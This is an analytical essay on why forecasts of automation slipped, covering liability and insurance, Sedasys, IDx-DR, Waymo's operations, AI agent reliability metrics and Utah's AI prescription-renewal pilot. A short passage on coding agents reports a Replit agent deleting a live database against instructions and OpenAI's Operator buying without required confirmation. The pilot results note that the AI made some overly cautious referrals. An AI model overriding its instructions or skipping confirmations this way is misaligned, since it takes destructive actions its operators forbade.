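No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed a driverless launch because it could not get insurance. This is only moderate evidence that none did, because companies seldom disclose such problems, and a carmaker that decided against a project for fear of lawsuits would have had no scheduled launch to delay. Start-ups without a wealthy parent company may also have found it harder to bear the risk.

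In 2025, the manufacturer of Aurora's trucks asked for an observer in the driver's seat because, it said, the vehicle contained prototype parts. Fear of liability may also have contributed, since anyone hurt in a crash would probably have sued the manufacturer too.

### Diagnoses without a doctor's signature

Insurance is a more visible obstacle in American radiology. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself. The insurer Berkley calls one of its clauses an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors already account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Mousa argues that hospitals cannot afford to let software sign reports without insurance, but does not say what share of policies exclude software diagnoses.

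Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-disease system IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the system's mistakes, provided they follow the FDA's conditions for using it. Like Mercedes, the company accepts liability only under the conditions for which it designed the system. Clinics have been slow to adopt IDx-DR despite this promise, so liability cannot have been the only obstacle.

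When a doctor makes the final decision, courts have tended to hold the doctor responsible. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering Britain and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold the developers of medical AI liable. Radiologists seem to expect this. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

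#### Mock juries

Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid AI because juries would punish them for following unusual advice from it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).

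| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Five times the standard dose | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Rejecting the unusual advice therefore gave the doctor no protection. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new groups of Americans and Germans. They included a group of German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. All three groups again rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but the difference among Americans shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The researchers concluded that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to medical AI.

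Radiologists face a different risk when the software finds something they miss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

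On these figures, a radiologist who missed a bleed would fare worse in court for having used the software if it had caught more than about a quarter of such misses. But good software should also reduce the number of misses, and so of lawsuits. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

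A later experiment by the same group, with 282 participants, compared two ways for radiologists to work with AI. When the radiologist read a scan only once, with the AI's warning already visible, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the warning and again afterwards, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading every scan twice would protect the radiologist but use up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

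The participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or argue with other jurors, so the percentages may not carry over to real trials. In all four experiments, a doctor made the final decision, so the results cannot show how a jury would treat a hospital that had let software decide alone.

### ROBODOC in the German courts

Germany is the clearest case of lawsuits turning people against an autonomous machine already in regular use. German hospitals began using ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone for hip replacements, in the 1990s. Some patients later had a limp or lasting pain, which they blamed on muscle or nerve damage during the operation, and many sought compensation. By the mid-2000s the hospitals had largely stopped using the robot.

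In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a patient who had nerve damage after an operation in which a machine cut the bone. The court judged her doctors by what they had told her. It held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks, but the patient still lost because her doctors had warned her about nerve damage.

Lawsuits were probably not the only reason hospitals gave up ROBODOC. Operations took longer than with hand tools, and surgeons disagreed about whether patients benefited. If the robot had clearly produced better results, hospitals would have had a stronger defence and more reason to keep it.

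### New rules on who pays

Britain settled who would compensate victims well before it allowed driverless cars. Under a 2018 law, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays anyone hurt and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each approved vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that happen while the system is driving, but must take over when prompted. A licensed operator oversees journeys in cars with nobody in charge.

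The European Union has made it easier to sue manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the injured person shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for faults introduced by their later updates. The directive may make some companies more cautious, but it came too late to explain why earlier forecasts failed.

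### Did liability change the date or the design?

Uncertainty about liability does not appear to have been the main obstacle to driverless taxis. The first services opened in the United States and China, and the American companies started without clear rules on compensation. Britain and Germany had such rules. Britain's date from 2018, and German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for most crashes, even if the keeper was not careless, with compulsory insurance paying the victim. Britain had not yet given full legal permission for driverless cars, but Germany had allowed them since 2021, so clear compensation rules were not enough to bring a service.

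Liability probably had more influence on who owns and supervises the machines than on how quickly they were deployed. A manufacturer that sold driverless cars would be responsible for vehicles it no longer controlled, whereas a company that runs them as taxis can withdraw them as soon as it finds a fault. Level 2 systems leave most of the responsibility with the driver, and assistive software leaves it with the doctor. Courts had already applied the same principle to aircraft. Marchant and Lindor cite a 1949 ruling on a mid-air collision, in which the judge blamed the pilot of a plane on autopilot for failing to keep a lookout.

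But these arrangements have other explanations. Robotaxi companies choose easy streets because the technology works better there, and American hospitals need a doctor's signature to collect payment from Medicare.

Liability can also delay an expected product by influencing what companies design. If fear of lawsuits led carmakers to sell systems that drivers must supervise, it helped postpone the private driverless car many people imagined in 2012. In radiology, insurance that covers only doctor-reviewed scans directly discourages autonomous software. Removing that exclusion alone would probably change little, because Medicare's payment rule and the narrow range of today's products would remain obstacles. Reliability is less of a problem for software that only filters out normal X-rays or mammograms, so insurance and payment rules may together be holding it back.

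## Records of use and cost: why permitted systems can stay little used

In May 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients during a colonoscopy. Journalists wrote that it might one day replace anaesthetists, who are among the best-paid doctors in the United States. In March 2016 the company said it would stop selling the machine, which only a handful of hospitals had bought. Sedasys worked and was approved, so its failure helps show how much cost and demand alone can limit a machine's use.

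### Sedasys

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative that American rules reserve for people trained in anaesthesia. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked. A member of the medical team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated the starting dose from the patient's weight. The machine could never raise the dose by itself. It monitored breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

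Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) put the cost of the sedation machine at $150 to $200 per patient, while an anaesthetist could cost up to $2,000. Tobe, who published a robotics news site, put the anaesthetist's cost at $600 to $2,000.

Sedasys also worked well. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,677 colonoscopies with the system at Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room, compared with 46 for those given older sedatives the year before. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, but the sedation caused no serious harm. Five of the researchers had worked as consultants for Sedasys, though an earlier randomised trial of 1,000 patients had also found faster recovery and fewer problems with low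 oxygen.

#### Why hospitals did not buy it

The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 over safety concerns, and Johnson & Johnson later won approval by accepting limits on its use. Hospitals could use the machine only for moderate sedation or lighter, on fairly healthy adults having one of two kinds of examination. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site in case of an emergency. To get that last condition lifted, the company had to run two more studies, one with 7,430 patients, to show that anaesthesia staff rarely had to step in.

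Anaesthetists had lobbied against Sedasys for years. When approval began to look likely, their professional society pressed for restrictive guidelines instead. *Case study*, by the US government statistics agency NCSES, attributes Sedasys's failure to a lack of demand, caused by this opposition and by the limits on what the machine could do. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a 2018 review, adds that the machine changed doses too slowly for short examinations and that moderate sedation did not satisfy all patients and doctors.

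Money was at least as important. If Sedasys replaced an anaesthetist, the patient's insurer saved the anaesthetist's fee, but a clinic that had been earning money from that fee lost that income. Lin and colleagues write that American clinics had strong financial reasons to keep using anaesthetists. Ready (2016) reports in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* that the share of colonoscopy patients who received anaesthesia services, the expensive care that Sedasys was supposed to replace, rose from about 14% in 2003 to nearly 50% in 2013.

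The comparison with a $2,000 anaesthetist was also misleading for some hospitals that bought the machine. At a Seattle hospital, Sedasys replaced older sedatives that a nurse gave under the direction of the doctor doing the colonoscopy, so there was no anaesthetist's fee to save. The hospital saved about $14,000 a month in overtime because patients recovered faster. But the machine's fees, at $150 per colonoscopy for 2,677 colonoscopies a year, would come to about $33,000 a month. The hospital would have needed to fit in more patients, or attract them from competitors, to make up the difference.

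When Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys, the Seattle team switched to ordinary programmable pumps, which nurses controlled under the same dosing and safety rules. The team had treated more than 200 patients this way when it published its results. For this hospital, the right to give propofol without an anaesthetist seems to have been much more valuable than Sedasys's automation.

Regulation and payment therefore both reduced demand for Sedasys. Dropping the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site would have increased demand, especially at small clinics that had none. But clinics that earned money from anaesthetists would still have had little reason to switch, so payment was probably the bigger obstacle. Lin and colleagues expected demand to grow if insurers paid one fixed price for the whole colonoscopy, because the clinic would then keep any savings.

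### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, the program that detects diabetic eye disease, faced fewer obstacles than Sedasys. Many people who need screening meet the conditions on its label, no specialist has to be on site, and its maker covers damages from its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that in a trial of 900 patients the program detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

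Clinics had no billing code for this kind of test until January 2021, almost three years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR. The code, 92229, covers any program that checks photographs of the eye for the disease without a doctor. Medicare later set a national price for it, which was $45.75 in 2023. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, welcomed Medicare's decision and said that innovation was hard and getting paid for it was even harder.

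Few patients with diabetes have had an AI test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Medical Dialogues' *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* describes a 2024 study of nearly five million Americans with diabetes. Only 4.2% had any imaging for the disease, and no more than 0.09%, or about 4,500 people, had the AI test. Even among patients who had imaging, at most about one in 50 had a result from AI.

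Medicare claims for AI services have grown from a very low base. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts claims under every billing code specific to AI, including those for heart disease. These claims rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, the latest year it covers. About 105,000 people received such care in 2023, out of more than 60 million on Medicare. The eye test was among the five most used services, but fewer than 40,000 Medicare patients in total had it through 2023. Some of the growth came from research. Almost 40,000 patients had a heart test that the Mayo Clinic was probably studying in a trial, although its billing code dated only from January 2023.

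The figures here may be out of date. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, but that doesn't show how often they use it. KFF Health News describes one group of clinics that did about 700 AI eye exams in a year, or roughly three per working day. At Medicare's 2023 price, 700 exams would bring in about $32,000. That money has to cover the camera, the software and the time of the person who takes the photographs, so a clinic with fewer patients could easily lose money.

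Each exam can still be worth a lot to the patient. Nearly a quarter of those 700 exams found the disease. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going on to see an eye specialist. But the clinic that buys the camera gets little of the resulting income or savings. The specialist earns the fee for treating these patients, and any savings from preventing blindness go mostly to insurers and the patients themselves, years later.

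Screening can reach most patients without autonomous software, as it has in England, where trained people graded the photographs. Retinal Physician reports that the national programme, which began in 2003, was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2017–18, or 82.7% of those it invited. Cheaper grading helps only if patients come in to be photographed. The English programme invites them and pays for the test as a public service, whereas an American clinic has to decide for itself whether screening is worthwhile.

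#### When Medicare paid for software that did not help

By contrast, American radiologists widely used the computer-aided mammography programs of the 2000s, even though the programs did not help clinics find significantly more cancers. Mousa explains that Medicare began paying for the software in 2001, which gave radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

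Radiologists may also have used the software because they believed the promising early tests. Even so, a tool with disappointing results reached three quarters of patients when each use brought a payment, while IDx-DR and Sedasys reached very few. The number of people using a medical program is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

### The people behind driverless cars

Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans and refuels the car, closes doors that passengers leave open and talks to police officers who have blocked the road. A driverless taxi company has to pay other people to do these jobs. Waymo has depot staff, support agents who talk to riders, and roadside crews who collect stranded cars. It has also paid gig workers to close doors, because its cars cannot drive away with one open.

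Waymo calls its remote assistance staff "fleet response" agents. Their work costs little on an ordinary day. The 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 come to about 73 an hour. If each took three minutes of an agent's time, fewer than four agents would be busy on average across the state. Even if the workload were ten times larger, each agent would serve dozens of cars.

#### The power cut of December 2025

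A company that employs just enough agents for an average day will have too few when many cars need help at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests to confirm that dark junctions were safe to cross. If only one in five of the 7,000 crossings that day had led to a request, agents would have had 1,400 extra requests from one city, many of them within a few hours. Each car that stopped to wait could also make things harder for the cars behind it.

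Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. They worked in smaller power cuts, but Waymo had not adapted them to its larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is not entirely clear, since better software would have needed fewer checks.

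Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other. An agent handling one car at a time may not realise that another has to move first. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported from a later hearing that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also went unanswered for too long. Officials and the company agreed that Waymo relied too much on police and firefighters to move its stopped cars, so the city was providing some of Waymo's roadside staff for free.

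The robotics researcher Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should set rules for remote assistance. Requiring enough remote agents for a citywide emergency would make the service safer but more expensive, because most of them would be idle on a normal day. Waymo chose instead to make its cars request help less often during power cuts, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could cause a different surge of requests.

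#### Empty miles and the cost of a ride

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second quarter, according to Hubbard. The fleet drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles per ride, although the average passenger travelled only 4.25 miles.

The share of Waymo's miles driven with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58%, but it lost roughly half of that gain in the third quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, that its cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that the freeway withdrawal may have left them badly placed. Two of these causes could be temporary.

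Human taxi and Uber drivers also travel many miles without a passenger, but Uber drivers pay for the fuel and give up their own time, while Waymo bears the costs of its cars' empty miles. Waymo's cars needed remote help as often per mile as in the previous quarter, even though a larger share of their miles were empty. Hubbard concludes that the amount of remote help depends on how far the cars drive rather than how many people they carry.

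Waymo does not publish what a ride costs to provide. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other young businesses. The group lost more than $4 billion in 2024, and most of that money probably went on development and expansion. By a rough calculation, a car that cost $150,000, lasted five years and gave 18 rides a day would add about $4.60 to the cost of each ride, so the price of the car need not be the main problem. Charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots and staff add further costs that outsiders can't estimate well.

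We therefore cannot say whether Waymo makes or loses money on an average ride, or whether cost is what limits its growth. The empty miles suggest that by mid-2026 a shortage of cars was not the only limit on its growth in California, though more cars could still have allowed it to open a service in other cities.

### Why faster reading can create more work

Radiologists spend less time reading scans than many forecasters assumed. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which found that interpreting images took up 36% of their time. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a requested scan was the right one.

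On these figures, software that halved reading time would save only 18% of a radiologist's hours. If the other tasks grew in proportion to the number of scans, 22% more scans would keep the same number of radiologists fully occupied. Even software that did all the reading would leave 64% of the work, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once scans had risen by 56%.

The number of scans has increased by that much before. Between 2000 and 2008, it rose by 60% per 1,000 insured Americans. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which radiologists could read faster. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result.

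Shorter waits probably explain part of the increase. Before digital systems, the typical X-ray report for a patient sent home from an emergency department took 76 hours, and doctors often had to decide on treatment before it arrived. With digital systems, it took 38 hours. Faster scanning and reporting also made new uses practical. Doctors once reserved whole-body CT scans for exceptional injuries, but began to order them routinely for accident victims.

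Economists call this the Jevons paradox, where making something more efficient increases the total work or material that goes into it. It happens only if demand grows enough to outweigh the drop in work per unit. Faster reading may not have caused the 60% rise, because scanners also improved in those years and American doctors usually earned more by doing more scans.

AI might increase demand for scans less than digital images did. Suppose a scan costs $300, including $50 for the radiologist. Software that halved the radiologist's part would lower the total price by only about 8%, which is unlikely to persuade many doctors to order more scans. Faster results could matter more, but a hospital that already reports urgent scans within an hour has much less waiting time to remove than it did in 2000.

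The 36% figure may also be too low for many radiologists today. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. Software that speeds up reading would therefore affect them more than radiologists in hospitals. If reading took up 90% of their time, software that halved it would save 45% of their hours, and the number of scans would have to rise by 82% to fill those hours.

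The same reader thought regulation and payment rules had protected radiologists more than growing demand had. But a rule that a doctor must read every scan creates more work only if the number of scans grows.

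## What the record implies for forecasts about general AI agents

A general AI agent is a program that carries out many kinds of task by acting on its own, such as by writing and running code, filling in web forms or placing orders. Most are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Forecasters now give dates for such agents, much as companies once did for driverless cars. How much the older record should count depends on whether an agent's work shares the features that made driving slow to automate.

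### The case for expecting similar delays

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for applying the record to general AI agents in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, machines can't learn through practice where errors have serious consequences, test scores overstate how useful a program is at work, and organisations are slow to change.

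The harm that errors cause limits learning by trial and error well beyond driving. A badly booked trip does far less harm than a crash, but a travel company still can't let an agent practice on real customers. Software mostly escapes this limit, because a developer can give an agent copies of a program and a set of tests, let it fail thousands of times overnight and then delete the copies. Mathematicians can do much the same with a proof checker. In medicine, the limit applies in full, because only patients can show whether a treatment was right.

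The evidence that test scores mislead has grown since the essay appeared. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the request was reworded. Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the study, which used only two sets of tasks. But METR, a separate research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance drops substantially when METR judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

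However, the essay has aged badly on software. It said AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure time saved, but companies would be unlikely to give so much of the work to a tool that was only modestly useful.

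As evidence that organisations adapt slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also point out that electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

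The critique objects that the survey left out companies that build AI into their own systems, and that smartphones and social media became widespread within years. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. That is a fair defense of a capability forecast but not of a deployment forecast, which is partly about institutions. A better reply is that some institutions move much faster than others. A software company can give its engineers an agent without asking a regulator, an insurer or Medicare, and the agent works with the files and tools the engineers already have.

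Narayanan and Kapoor's firmest prediction was that AI would keep spreading slowly in highly consequential tasks. Driving, diagnosis and aviation all fit that prediction. It is much less certain whether the delays also apply to ordinary office work.

### Work that someone can check first

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis in 2023, warned that year against reading too much into them. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and a good driver is one who avoids mistakes in the rare difficult ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests, think again and redo their work. Christiano accepted, however, that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough was much bigger than test scores suggested, and he expected it to appear throughout machine learning.

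A little arithmetic shows how much checking can help. Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability $p$, and a check catches a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers while passing every right one. If the agent tries again whenever its answer fails the check, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If an agent is right half the time and a check catches 99% of its errors, retrying until an answer passes would give right answers 99% of the time, after about two attempts on average. A self-driving car can't use this method because it can't undo a turn across traffic.

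The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is only partly true. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. On a task it always fails, every retry produces another wrong answer that the check might accept. If the chance of that is 1% each time, the chance of accepting a wrong answer within five attempts is about 5%. A company would do better to limit the retries and then pass the task to an engineer.

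Tests also have to cover the right errors. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that failures in serious software can do great harm, as they can in driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Tests usually catch a broken button, but they can miss a security hole if nobody thought to look for it. Christiano's argument therefore holds for most faults in a program, but Karpathy's applies to the few that could do the most damage.

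### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

METR measures an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

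Half the time is not often enough for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate what the same agent could do dependably. Suppose it has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If $T$ is the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

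$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

To find the longest task it completes with probability $p$, set $P(t)=p$:

$$t = T\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For 99% success, $t$ is about $T/69$, so an agent that completes 69-minute tasks half the time can be trusted to complete only one-minute tasks 99% of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by ten. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows tenfold in about two years, so Ord estimated that each extra nine would take roughly that long.

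The real figures are probably worse. Kwa and colleagues found that agents managed 80% success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a third. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his assumption in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton allowed the failure rate to change during a task by adding an exponent $k$:

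$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, which means they become less likely to fail the longer they have kept going. For a given 50% horizon, this means fewer failures on very long tasks than a constant rate would give, but more on short ones. The table shows both cases for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, $k = 0.6$ |
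|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the rule of three, to show 99% success at a given task length, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of that length without failing once, and one faulty task in the set could spoil the result.

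Long task horizons have also become difficult to measure. In May 2026 METR added an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best model Ord discussed a year earlier had a horizon of 59 minutes.

#### Driving against software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

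The driving figure comes from Tesla owners who recorded how far their cars went before a person had to take over. METR converted the distances into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. Owners may have used the software mainly where they expected it to work, and METR had no comparable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. The comparison therefore shows how fast one company's system improved, not how fast driving software can improve.

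At Tesla's rate, a tenfold increase in the distance between failures would take about five and a half years. At the four-month doubling time typical of software, it would take 13 months. Karpathy also described slow progress, saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the number. If software agents also have to gain reliability one nine at a time, they could still do it several times faster than cars have.

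#### Which failures need the nines

Waymo shows that a service can start without many nines of reliability for every kind of failure. Its cars in California stop for remote help about once every 200 miles, so an average ride has roughly a 2% chance of needing it, which is only 98% reliability. But Waymo's cars have been in an injury crash only about once every 1.5 million miles, or once for every 7,000 or so requests for help. This ratio is approximate because the two rates come from different periods and areas. Even so, the cars reached several more nines for avoiding injury crashes than for driving without help, because Waymo could tolerate frequent stops but not frequent injuries.

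*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures in similar terms, with most harmless and a few catastrophic. An average success rate counts both kinds the same. An agent that fails 2% of the time by asking for help is much safer than one that fails 0.1% of the time by deleting a customer's records.

An agent can only ask for help if it can tell that it is about to fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in each answer. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their success rate than older models' was. But on one of the two sets of tasks, recent models were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse.

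### Agents in software

Coding agents spread quickly although they were unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to engineers reviewing the agents' code before it takes effect. But radiologists also review what assistive software produces, and many were slow to use it, so human review cannot be the whole explanation. Software companies also keep the savings when an agent saves time, and they can adopt one without outside approval.

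When companies relaxed their review of agents' actions, some errors got through. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. Neither incident stopped the spread of agents, partly because a company can often restore a database from a backup.

Companies needed no permit to use coding agents, so regulation cannot have delayed the first wave of them. It could still interrupt later waves, as it interrupted Cruise's robotaxi service in 2023. A forecaster who assumed that the service would keep running once it had opened would have been wrong.

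### An AI that renews prescriptions

Medicine offers the closest test of a general model with real authority. American laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use an AI to renew prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

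Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a patient renews a prescription through Doctronic's AI. She confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI can renew a medicine for up to 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed it, and Doctronic excluded all injections. The company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. From then on, the AI handles requests alone unless its own rules require a clinician.

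Utah kept several ways to limit harm from the AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts 12 months, requires monthly reports and lets the state end it at any time. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of its members called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive specific rules to test AI and gather data. Utah therefore gave permission to obtain proof of safety, whereas the FDA normally asks for proof before giving permission.

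#### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% when it includes cases where a second physician approved after the first had asked for more information. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician, and physicians judged about three in ten of those referrals too cautious.

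These figures are encouraging but limited. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not catch a kidney problem that the patient had forgotten to mention but that a health record might reveal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot.

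The pilot is also small. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Some patients may have given up or asked for a medicine not on the list. In July physicians were still reviewing every order. Removing the legal barrier did not by itself produce an autonomous service of any significant size, though the state designed the pilot to start slowly.

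With so few renewals, serious harm would be hard to detect. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious mistake would rule out only a rate above 1.2%. To show that the AI causes serious harm less than once in 10,000 renewals, Doctronic would need 30,000 renewals without serious harm. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take more than 35 years. A national service could collect the same evidence in weeks, but a regulator would have to allow the service first.

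Utah has not waited for such evidence. In October 2026 it approved three more medical pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, is allowed to use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with physicians reviewing its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

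### Forecasting in stages

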